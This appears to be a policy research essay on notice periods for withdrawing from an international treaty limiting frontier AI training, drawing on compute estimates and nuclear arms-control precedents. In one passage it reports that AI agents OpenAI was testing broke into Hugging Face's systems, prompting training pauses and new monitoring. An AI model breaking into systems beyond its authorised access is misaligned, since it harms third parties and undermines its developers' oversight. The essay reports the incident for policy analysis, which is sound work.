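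The withdrawal clause is a small part of what Finke recommends. His treaty would last five years, while a new organization proposed conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it. Finke rates exit conditions on accuracy, meaning how well they reflect whether the risks of AI have been dealt with. He rates withdrawal for extraordinary events low because a state may leave for reasons unrelated to whether AI has become safer.

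Finke includes the clause mainly because a country outside the treaty might develop frontier AI. If no outside country had a realistic chance of doing so, he would leave the clause out. He bases this on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and on the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

The naval treaty is an odd example because it had a withdrawal clause, which Japan used. It did not allow exit before the end of 1936, so it is better evidence for a long lock-in period than for having no clause. Leaving the clause out of a five-year treaty would probably bind each party for the full five years, unless all the others agreed to let it leave or it could rely on a breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. The Vienna Convention's fallback of twelve months' notice applies only to treaties with no provision for ending, and a fixed end date probably counts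 as one.

### What if the assumptions behind four months change?

Finke notes that his figure depends on how fast countries can build data centers and how well the parties can monitor outsiders. He takes the build time from a single facility, the fastest completed so far. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data center, which would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would take twelve months to build, and by the same reasoning the notice period could be three times as long. Using the fastest case protects a party from remaining bound for too long, but the other parties would lose up to eight months of warning.

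The right notice period also depends on the treaty's compute limit. Finke assumes a high limit, about as much compute as one American data center contributes to a current frontier model. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far lower. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could reach it in about 12 days at full speed. An outsider could put a thousand chips in an existing building, so construction time would hardly matter. Under a limit that low, Finke's method would give a notice period of a few weeks, shorter than in any of the arms-control treaties.

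Monitoring, by contrast, would allow a longer notice period. An outsider has to buy chips, and the parties might see the purchases well before construction began. If that gave them six months' additional warning, a party could safely accept ten months' notice instead of four. If the parties could stop the sales altogether, they would have no outsider to fear, and so no reason for a short notice period and, by Finke's argument, no need for a withdrawal clause. MIRI's draft is meant to achieve this by tracking existing chips and banning sales to countries outside the treaty.

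Leaving is also probably not the best response to an outsider. If one party withdrew, the others would still be under the limit, with two rivals ahead of them. They would probably give notice too, and the treaty would collapse. The parties could instead raise the limit together. Finke's treaty already includes gradual increases, and an emergency rule could allow one within weeks if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was about to catch up. The parties would stay ahead while keeping the inspections and the limits on each other.

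The parties would have to agree to a joint increase, though, and they would not benefit equally. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a higher limit might help the United States more, and China could object or ask for something in return. The parties would still need some right to leave in case they could not agree, but withdrawal would no longer have to be fast enough to deal with every outsider.

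### Can one notice period satisfy both arguments?

If both proposals' figures were correct for the same treaty, no notice period would work. The period would have to last at least twelve months so that the departing state had time to give up its chips, but at most four months so that it could stay ahead of anyone outside the treaty.

The two proposals differ in whom they protect as well as in the length of notice. MIRI's terms protect the remaining parties from the state that leaves, while Finke's protect the departing state from a country outside the treaty. A government leaving for Finke's reason could not use MIRI's clause, however short the notice period, because it would have to surrender the chips it needed to compete.

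A treaty could set two periods, for example four months when an outsider was catching up and twelve months otherwise. But under the usual supreme-interests clause each state judges its own reasons, so every departing government would claim to fear an outsider. The shorter period would therefore have to require a finding by the treaty's inspectors or the agreement of the other parties.

The proposals are easier to reconcile in light of their assumptions. MIRI assumes that the parties control nearly all advanced chips and would use force against a country that tried to build superintelligence. An outsider could then hardly catch up, so the maximum notice period matters little, and notice can last as long as it takes to remove the chips. Finke assumes that the parties cannot halt anyone's development and that a state complies mainly to protect its reputation, so the maximum matters a great deal.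 But parties that weak could not make a departing state hand over its chips either. The minimum notice period would therefore depend on how soon that state could train a forbidden system and how long the others needed to respond, rather than on how long removal takes.

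## How quickly could a departing state resume frontier development?

A state that still had its AI chips and its best model could probably build a forbidden system within one to four months of leaving a treaty. If it had dismantled its chips and chip factories, it would probably need five years or more, unless it could get chips from abroad. These figures are estimates, since no state has ever stopped and restarted frontier development.

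Resumption time ends when the state has a new system above the treaty's limit, which may be months after it starts training one. There are up to five stages: obtaining chips; preparing data centers and their power supply; reassembling staff, code and data; completing the main training run; and post-training the system. Some stages can overlap, since the state can build a data center and run small experiments while the chips are on order.

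### Obtaining chips and building data centers

The research organization Epoch AI tracks the hardware behind AI. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough times for getting more of it:

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Rent hundreds or a few thousand chips | Days |
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
| Build a data center for hundreds of thousands of chips | Usually 1–2 years |
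| Greatly expand an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

All of these times assume willing sellers, which a state leaving an AI treaty might not have. Rented chips would be enough to break a strict treaty. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can train with about 10^24 FLOP on rented chips, which is the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

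The large data center built fastest so far is Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI finished in 122 days after others had told it to expect two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That matches the four-month build time Finke uses. His twelve-month figure for a gigawatt site is the same as xAI's forecast for a second data center, Colossus 2, as reported in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

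Colossus 2 took slightly longer than that. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of construction to 28 February 2025, when workers began clearing land next to an existing building. The site had 490 megawatts of computing equipment by 6 April 2026 and 946 megawatts by 15 June. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 percent, based on the ratios in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, so the whole site passed one gigawatt between those two dates, 13 to 15 and a half months after work began.

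Other gigawatt sites have taken longer, up to 3.6 years by Epoch AI's count in November 2025. At that time, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data center in Texas to pass one gigawatt in July 2026, but its *AI data centers updates* suggest that Abilene reached roughly that size at the start of November.

However, a departing state could resume frontier development with less than a gigawatt. The first part of Colossus 2 was running by 19 October 2025, less than eight months after the land clearing. That part had as much computing power as 278,000 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI had trained Grok 4, one of the leading models of 2025, on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.

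A state that already had empty buildings could move faster still. Epoch AI assumes that a data center normally starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network. Getting electricity can add further delay, but xAI avoided some of it by installing gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. A government that wanted a data center urgently could waive its own permit rules.

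None of this would apply if the treaty let existing data centers keep running permitted models. The state would only have to switch the chips from running models to training them. That might take days or weeks, or longer if the site lacked the fast connections between chips that large training runs need.

### Training the model

The main training run, or pre-training, is the long first stage of making a new model. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It calculates that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer could get a better model by starting later with better chips and algorithms. On its central estimate, runs reach that limit around May 2027, which implies that they lasted about six or seven months in 2026. The 90 percent interval for that date is wide, from August 2025 to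 September 2029.

A government could shorten training by using more chips. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Running at 30 percent of their top speed, those chips could repeat all of Grok 4's training in about two weeks. At 10 percent, a more realistic figure for reinforcement learning, it would take five to six weeks. A copy of Grok 4 would no longer be at the frontier, but its training compute would be about 500 times the MIRI draft's limit.

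Post-training can improve an existing model without another long pre-training run. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model because a larger pre-training run would have taken too long (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*). A state racing to get ahead of its former treaty partners would have the same reason to start with post-training.

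Post-training can also use far fewer chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes adjusting every parameter, or internal number, of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, on 128 Huawei chips. Those chips have the computing power of roughly 97 H100s, based on Epoch AI's figures for a Huawei data center. That is six times what MIRI's draft allows outside a monitored facility, but it would take up only a small part of an ordinary data center. The training used a set of 50,000 examples, which is a much smaller job than substantially improving a frontier model. The experiment is good evidence that a small cluster can modify a large model, but we can infer little from it about how much hardware a real advance would need.

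The staff, code and data may be harder to replace than the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs for released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure of its methods before it pays for a long run.

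A state that deleted its models but kept the records of its experiments could train new ones with perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the original compute. If it had lost the records too, it would have to repeat some of the experiments, but it might avoid others by studying what developers elsewhere had done. Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier avoid experiments in this way. MiniMax's figures suggest that they do, but Z.ai's do not, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question.

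### Estimates for four starting positions

Adding up the stages gives a rough range for each starting position. Every number in this table is an estimate. Times are measured from the day the state's obligations end, assuming it made no preparations before then.

| Starting position | Getting hardware ready | Experiments and pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and model weights intact | 0–1 month | None | 1–3 months | 1–4 months |
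| Chips intact, weights deleted | 0–1 month | 2–10 months | 1–3 months | 3–14 months |
| Weights intact, chips held abroad | 3–11 months | None | 1–3 months | 4–14 months |
| Chips and chip factories dismantled | 4.5 to more than 10 years | 2–10 months | 1–3 months | 5 to more than 10 years |

A model's weights are the internal numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. The estimate of one to three months for post-training is a judgment. A run as large as all of Grok 4's training would take two to six weeks on the biggest existing site, but developers also have to prepare the tasks and test the results. A small improvement could be ready sooner.

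Deleting the weights probably adds less delay than the table suggests. The weights are only a file, and inspectors could hardly prove that no copy survived. Even a state that had deleted every copy could start from an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. A treaty cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks was about as good as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. The state would therefore be almost back in the first position, with a slightly weaker model to build on.

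If the chips are abroad, how quickly the departing state could resume depends on whether the country holding them returns them. If it returns them promptly, the state might need only three to five months to ship and reinstall them in buildings that still have power and cooling. If it refuses, the state would need about six months to buy replacements and up to five more to install them. If no one would sell, the state would have to make its own chips. Keeping the chips abroad therefore works best when the departing state cannot easily pressure the country that holds them.

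Dismantling the factories causes by far the longest delay. Even with cooperative suppliers, a new factory takes four to five years. Its machines come largely from ASML, which needs 12 to 18 months to deliver them. A state that could not buy from ASML would have to develop comparable machines itself. The upper end of the range, more than ten years, is a rough guess at how long that might take.

Smuggling could undermine these estimates. According to Epoch AI, trade records are consistent with smugglers having brought more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At about $31,000 per H100, the price Scher and colleagues imply, $3 billion would buy around 96,000 chips, nearly as much computing power as xAI used for Grok 4. A state could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP with only a thousand H100s, which would cost about $31 million and take under six weeks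 at 30 percent of their top speed. The five-year figure is only realistic if the remaining parties can track chips worldwide.

If the treaty capped only training, preparing during the notice period would also shorten these times. A state in the third position might then resume frontier development as quickly as one that had never given up its chips.

### Evidence from the company pauses of 2026

Two AI companies stopped and restarted some of their training in 2026, which suggests how long a restart takes when the equipment is still in place. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28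 August, less than seven weeks after the break-in, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for better monitoring software.

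Both companies spent the pauses on security. OpenAI isolated its training systems more thoroughly and expanded its monitoring, and Anthropic built a program to watch for dangerous behavior. A government leaving a treaty to get ahead might skip that work. The pauses therefore suggest that a developer with everything in place can restart large training runs within weeks, and that the restart may be only a small part of the delay.

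These pauses are weak evidence about a state that has kept to a treaty for years, because the companies never really shut down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's smaller training runs, other research and customer products all continued. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an essay on the website LessWrong, says that both companies paused only the parts of their work that they could not trust. They kept their engineers employed and their chips running, and the people who had designed the interrupted runs were there to restart them.

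After five or ten years under a treaty, many of those people would have moved to other work or retired. The chips would be old, and some would have failed. The training code might not run on newer chips without changes, and engineers would have to rediscover whatever their predecessors had not written down. But a treaty that let companies keep serving existing models would prevent much of this loss, since someone would have to maintain the data centers and the software.

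Nuclear testing is a closer comparison because it involves governments and a longer stop. An informal test moratorium lasted almost three years, and after it ended in 1961, the United States took almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. Some of that delay was political, since President John F. Kennedy did not announce his decision to resume until March 1962. But the United States had kept its weapons laboratories throughout the moratorium, so a country whose AI researchers had dispersed might take longer.

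### What could make resumption faster

Better algorithms could shorten the time needed to resume frontier development more than anything else. Epoch AI estimates that they make training about three times more efficient each year, with a range of two to six. At threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 after three years with about a twenty-seventh of the compute. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. If it ran at 30 percent of its top speed, it would need almost eight months to repeat Grok 4's training with the original methods, and about nine days with methods 27 times as efficient.

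How much of this progress would continue under a treaty depends on what the treaty restricts. If it capped only training compute, researchers could keep publishing better methods every year, and a departing state would use all of them at once. MIRI's draft restricts such research, but a few people working on algorithms would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a data center. A strict limit on compute might itself slow this research, because researchers need large experiments to learn which ideas work at scale.

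States could also accumulate chips during the treaty. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the treaty let that growth continue, a state that left after several years would have much more hardware than when it joined, so its first large training run could be larger or finish sooner.

AI systems might do much of the research themselves. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of AI coding agents so quickly that the value of that use has recently doubled about every month. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI automating its own research and development range from 2028 to 2033. They expect such systems could then produce far more capable ones within months or a few years. A state that had kept such a model could also use it to do the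 work of missing staff, such as repairing old code, designing experiments and explaining methods that the original engineers had forgotten.

However, spending on coding agents measures how much researchers use them and is weak evidence of how much faster the research goes. Growth at that rate also cannot last long, since twelve monthly doublings would multiply the spending by 4,096. Even an AI that was an excellent researcher would have to wait for chips to arrive and training runs to finish. AI might therefore shorten experiments a lot but construction only a little, which would help a state that still had its chips far more than one that had to rebuild its factories. How much AI could help also depends on when the treaty takes effect. MIRI's draft is meant to stop progress before any system can automate AI research, and if it succeeded, a departing state would have no such system to restart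 with.

### What could make resumption slower

Lost expertise would delay a return to the frontier, but if the treaty's compute limit were low, it might hardly delay a return to forbidden training. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active at a time, trained on 17 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations per active parameter per token, which here gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That exceeds MIRI's limit, even though the developers are small companies. They published their design, and a departing state's engineers could read reports like this one. The largest developers keep more of their methods secret, so a state that had lost its best researchers would have more trouble matching the most advanced models.

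Export controls are a better-documented obstacle. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and Huawei's Horinger site runs mainly on the company's own chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's in November 2026. The controls probably explain much of the gap, along with differences in investment and in Huawei's manufacturing. They have slowed China but not stopped it, since Horinger still has about four-fifths of the computing power xAI used for Grok 4.

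The same controls might work better against a departing state, because treaty members could coordinate them and would probably include the countries that make nearly all advanced chips and chip-making machines. They might work worse if the United States left, because it would take some of the most important suppliers with it. Controls also don't affect chips the state already has, so they can lengthen the last two ranges in the table much more than the first two.

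### How far could unrestrained developers move in each notice period?

One way to judge the length of a notice period is by how much AI would improve in that time without restrictions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks a measure called the time horizon. A system with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This does not mean that the system can run for two hours.

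Using METR's data up to April 2026, Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, or slightly more than four months. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(n/4) in n months:

| Notice period | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | Ottawa Convention | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | Outer Space Treaty | 8 times |
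| 24 months | Washington Naval Treaty | 64 times |
| 48 months | Paris Agreement, for a state that leaves as early as it can | 4,096 times |

The first two or three rows are more believable than the others. Suppose the best system starts with a horizon of eight hours. After a year it would manage tasks of 64 hours, or about eight working days. After four years it would manage tasks of 32,768 hours, or around 16 years of full-time work, and nobody has a set of 16-year software tasks to test it on. The effect of a small error in the doubling time also grows quickly. If the doubling time were six months instead of four, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.7 over three months, but by a factor of 256 instead of 4,096 over four years.

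The trend may not continue. Developers have relied on rapidly growing compute, and Epoch AI expects that growth to slow because each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time needed to obtain the hardware. Automated research could instead speed up the trend. A horizon eight times as long also does not make a system eight times as dangerous, since the tasks are all in software and a system that fails half the time may be of limited use for an attack.

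During a notice period, these figures apply only to a country outside the treaty, which could keep developing while the parties waited. The treaty still binds all the parties, so none of them may train a system above the limit, and their horizons would grow only as far as permitted research allowed. The figures would apply to the departing state only after it had left and gone through the stages above. It would then start from the point where the treaty had halted it, and for a while it might advance faster than the old trend, because its first large run could use several years of better algorithms and additional chips.

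## How much warning would the other parties need?

The other parties would probably need three months to more than a year of warning, depending on how they planned to respond. A government with its forces ready could attack a data center within weeks, but sanctions might not change the departing state's mind even after a year.

Response time runs from the day of the notice until the remaining parties have an effective response in place. In that time they must verify what the departing state has, decide what to do about it, and carry out the decision. The most useful estimates of how long this takes come from the nuclear negotiations with Iran, where officials and their critics argued openly about how much warning was enough.

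### Verifying, deciding and acting

Inspectors can confirm an open violation quickly. Heinonen (2015), who had been in charge of inspections at the IAEA, estimated in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that the agency would notice one in Iran within two weeks at worst, and that its board would need another week or two to act. A hidden violation would take about three months to confirm, because laboratories need at least two months to analyze samples from the suspected site and roughly another month to analyze a second set.

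A notice of withdrawal saves some of this time, because the departing state has announced what it is doing. Inspectors would still have to establish how many chips the state has, where they are, and which existing models it could build on. They might need only a few weeks to update the count if they had tracked chips throughout the treaty, but three months would be a better guess if they suspected hidden clusters.

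Reaching a joint decision can take much longer. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a reprint of a Washington Post article critical of the planned Iran deal, predicts that after a suspected violation, American agencies would spend months checking the intelligence, the IAEA would spend months negotiating access, and the Security Council would need at least a few more months to agree on sanctions.

Events have since given some support to this pessimism. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025 but did not report the breach to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later. Some of that delay was probably deliberate, since governments may hold back a referral while they negotiate. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the board's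 finding. A single government with plans already made can evidently act far sooner than a group that must agree on each step.

The time needed to act depends on the response the parties choose:

- **Negotiation** can succeed within three months, as it did for a while with North Korea in 1993, but the postal dispute between the United States and the other members took most of a year.
- **Sanctions** are slow. The physicist Robert Goldston called it "illusory" to expect new ones to change Iran's decision to build a bomb within a year.
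- **Military action** is the fastest. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) estimates that the United States or Israel would need no more than a few weeks to do what damage they could to Iran's enrichment plants.
- **Defensive preparation** is the hardest to estimate. Governments might repair software that a more capable AI could attack, or protect power grids and chip factories. Urgent repairs could take weeks and the rest years.
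- **Restarting their own development** could take the remaining parties one to four months if they still had their chips and models, but they could not lawfully begin until they were free of the treaty too.

The other parties can begin responding before the notice if a government considers its exit in public. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported that Iran's parliament had withdrawal on its agenda by October 2026. But a treaty cannot rely on such an early sign.

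### Time limits based on technical speed

Nuclear inspectors have tried to match their deadlines to how fast a state could build a weapon. In 1977 a group of experts advising the IAEA proposed detection goals, which set how quickly inspectors should discover that a state has diverted enough material for a bomb. The goals depend on conversion time, meaning the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives both sets of figures:

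| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times rest on the cautious assumption that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its methods on substitute materials, and has built the rest of the bomb. The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the same estimates. The comparable assumption for an AI treaty would be that a departing state has its data centers, staff and training code ready on the day it leaves.

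Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, checked the shortest conversion time against the making of the Hiroshima bomb. He calculated that Los Alamos made the last of the bomb's uranium parts in nine days or less, so an estimate of seven to ten days seemed reasonable. The one-month detection goal made little sense to him, because a state could finish its weapon parts before inspectors were due to notice anything missing. A month was also too short for diplomacy, or even for the IAEA's staff to write a report and its board to send it to the Security Council.

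Cochran's criticism also applies to notice periods. The IAEA started from how fast a violator could act and did not ask how long other governments would need to respond. Inspectors can meet a deadline based only on technical speed and still leave governments no time to stop the violator.

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal started from how long the other parties would need to respond. They measured Iran's "breakout time," the time it would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb if it stopped observing the limits. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary during the negotiations, says that before the talks this had fallen to a couple of months. The deal raised it to at least a year for the first ten years.

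*What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the one-year target to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left the White House. Samore said a year's notice would give the United States "more than enough time to destroy the facility." By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was calling a minimum of one year a "very clear standard," without mentioning force. Supporters assumed that a year would be enough to detect a violation, try sanctions and, if those failed, attack. Chin and Lincy doubt that sanctions could work that quickly, so they think the target depended on the threat of force, whether or not officials admitted it.

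The negotiators chose a year, then limited Iran's equipment so that enriching enough uranium for one bomb would take about that long. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the deal allowed 5,060 working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and a stockpile of 300 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium gas. Heinonen estimates that enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of work, and each of Iran's centrifuges could do up to one unit a year. At that rate, 5,060 centrifuges would need almost exactly a year. The stockpile would shorten that time a little, and machines running below their best would lengthen it.

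Unlike a notice period, limits on equipment also slow a state that breaks the treaty without giving notice, but this protection can shrink. Iran International's *US Officials* reports that in 2022 American officials expected a revived deal to give a breakout time of less than 12 months. The experience Iran's scientists had gained may explain why. The Washington Institute, an American research organization, warned that Iran's breakout time would fall to almost nothing by 2030 as the deal's limits expired. Better algorithms could similarly shorten AI training, but a notice period would still delay a lawful exit by the same number of months.

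Critics never agreed on whether a year was the right target. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that six months was enough to respond to an open breakout, by force if necessary. FPRI, an American research institute, questioned whether extra time helps at all, because a government already racing for a bomb is unlikely to negotiate. It suggested that a short breakout time might deter Iran more, since Iran would know that prompt military action was the only response left.

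Much of this disagreement arises because the critics have different responses in mind. Six months seems like plenty of time to someone planning an air strike, but far too little to someone planning sanctions. The parties to an AI treaty would therefore have to agree, at least roughly, on how they would respond before they could choose a notice period that gives them time to do so.

### An illustrative calculation

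A simple calculation shows how much warning different notice periods would give. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Let N be the notice period, B the time needed to build a data center, and T the time needed to train a system above the treaty's limit, all in months. The time from notice to a forbidden system depends on when the state builds:

- If the treaty bars building until the state has left, the total is N + B + T.
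- If the state may build during the notice period, the total is max(N, B) + T, where max(N, B) means the larger of the two.
- If the state finished its data center before giving notice, the total is N + T.

Suppose B is four months, the fastest a large data center has been built so far, and T is three months, within the range estimated earlier for a state that still has its chips. The table gives the warning in months.

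| Notice period | Building barred until exit | Building allowed during notice | Data center already finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 19 | 15 | 15 |

Barring construction during the notice period lengthens the warning by the notice period (N) or the construction time (B), whichever is shorter. If construction takes four months, the ban adds three months of warning when the notice period is three months, and four months when it is four months or longer. It adds no warning if the departing state's data center is ready.

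The total warning time has to be at least as long as the other parties need to respond. Einhorn's figure for Iran is six months, and the target in the Iran deal is twelve. My guess is that three months would suit a small group of governments that had already agreed on their response, and eighteen would suit a large group relying on sanctions.

T could also be much shorter than three months. A state that kept a capable model might improve it past the limit by post-training alone, and a fast, narrow improvement could plausibly take two weeks. The next table gives the shortest adequate notice period in months for both values of T.

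| Response time | Training time | Building barred until exit | Building allowed during notice | Data center already finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| 6 | 3 | None needed | None needed | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 18 | 3 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | None needed | None needed | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
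| 18 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The last column is the most realistic for post-training, because a state already running permitted models would have a working data center. The notice period is almost the only delay for that state, so it has to be nearly as long as the response time. Three months' notice would give the other parties three and a half months of warning, which is only slightly longer than Heinonen's estimate of the time needed to confirm a hidden violation.

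Some of the simplifications make the danger look closer than it would be. The calculation leaves out experiments, failed runs and delays in getting chips. It also stops at the first system above the limit, which may not be dangerous. FPRI similarly argues that one bomb's worth of uranium would not have given Iran a usable weapon, because it would have needed a test and then material for at least one more bomb. If an AI treaty's limit were far below the frontier, the parties might have months longer than the tables show.

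Other simplifications make the danger look more distant. The calculation assumes that the departing state obeys the treaty until the day it leaves and that inspectors would notice if it didn't. A state with hidden chips could have its system ready before the notice period ended.

### The limit set by a country outside the treaty

A notice period can also be too long. In Finke's scenario, a party needs to leave because a country outside the treaty is about to catch up. Let O be the time from when the parties discover that country's construction to when it has a system above the limit. If that country builds and trains as fast as a party would, O is B + T, or seven months.

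The departing party's total must then be no longer than O, or the outsider will finish first. But the remaining parties need that total to be at least as long as their response time. Both conditions can hold only if the response time is no longer than O.

If the remaining parties need six months to respond, and the departing party has a finished data center and three months of training left, only a notice period of three to four months works. If they need twelve months to respond, no period works, because they would need at least nine months' notice and the departing party could accept at most four. Changing the rules on construction doesn't help. A ban on building gives the remaining parties more warning, but it delays the party trying to stay ahead of the outsider by the same amount.

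The conflict can disappear if the outsider is slower. If it had to spend 12 months building a gigawatt data center, O would be 15 months, and a notice period of nine to twelve months would satisfy both conditions.

The outsider's lag depends on which countries have joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably need a couple of years. A treaty that includes both could therefore have a much longer notice period than one among Western countries, provided the parties acted while the outsider was still far behind. If they waited until it was ready to build at the limit, they would again have seven months.

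### Could a notice start a race?

A notice of withdrawal could lead the other parties to leave too and set off the competition the treaty was meant to prevent. How bad that would be depends on the treaty's purpose.

Some treaties, such as the Washington Naval Treaty, exist mainly to stop one state from getting an advantage over the others. Britain did not need to stop Japan from building battleships as long as it could build its own in time. If governments limited AI because each feared falling behind a rival, they could reasonably respond to a withdrawal by restarting their own development, and the threat of this might discourage anyone from leaving.

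A longer notice period does little to reduce the lead of the state that gives notice first. Suppose two rivals have equal hardware, and one gives notice. The other takes two months to decide to do the same, so it will leave the treaty two months later and its system will be two months behind. That gap is the same whether the notice period is three months or twelve.

If one state gave notice, every other party would have a reason to do the same immediately, before it knew whether the first state was serious. Giving notice also commits a state to little, since it can revoke the notice. Several states could therefore give notice as a precaution within weeks, and each government might read the others' notices as proof that an AI race had begun.

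Negotiators could reduce this pressure with a matching clause, which would let any other party leave on the same day as the first. A government could then wait and negotiate without falling behind, as long as it decided before that day. The notice period would need to cover only the time a government needs to decide and prepare. If it took two months to decide and four to build a data center, six months would be enough. The naval treaty had a stricter version, in which one power's notice ended the treaty for all five.

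Other treaties, most clearly MIRI's draft, would exist to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger of superintelligence, the other parties could not defend themselves by restarting development, because a second project would not make the first one safer and competition would give both a reason to hurry. A matching clause would be harmful in such a treaty, since it would give every party a faster way out as soon as one wanted to leave.

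The remaining parties would then have to change the departing state's mind or physically stop it. Persuasion and sanctions may take more than a year, while sabotage or an attack could take only weeks but might start a war. This makes the case for a long notice period much stronger, because governments should least want to use the quick responses.

Finke's position is harder to classify. He assumes that the main risks of AI threaten all of humanity, not just the countries developing it, yet he wants to let parties leave so they can stay ahead of an outsider. That makes sense only if the departing party would build its system more safely than the outsider, or could use its lead to stop the outsider. Otherwise its leaving would only add a second dangerous project.

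The parties might disagree about which kind of treaty they had signed. One government might see a withdrawal as a threat to human survival while another saw it as a chance to catch up, so they would want different notice periods.

### Alternatives to one fixed period

Negotiators could let the length of the notice period depend on the circumstances of the withdrawal, rather than fix one length for every case. They could also change what a departing state may do during that period.

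The treaty could freeze construction and chip purchases from the day a state gives notice, forbid that state to move its chips, and put inspectors in its data centers full time. In the calculation, the construction ban makes a difference of up to four months. Closer inspection could also shorten the response time, especially if the inspectors already had a reliable count of chips. Heinonen similarly recommended that the IAEA establish the number and location of all centrifuges in Iran at the start.

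The ban on moving chips may be as important as the ban on building. FPRI argued that Iran would have attempted a breakout at Fordow, an enrichment plant deep underground, and would have been most exposed while moving equipment in. But FPRI doubted that this would prompt other governments to attack. A state that spent its notice period moving AI chips into protected sites would similarly become harder to stop each month, without giving the other parties a single event to react to.

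Negotiators should also expect slow violations. Heinonen describes a "creep-out," in which Iran would gradually exceed its limit on enriched uranium. FPRI thought Iran might blame technical problems or shipping delays. Under an AI treaty, a departing state could report that its power meters had failed or that a shipment of chips had arrived by mistake. Inspectors would need authority to shut down equipment until the state had explained the problem.

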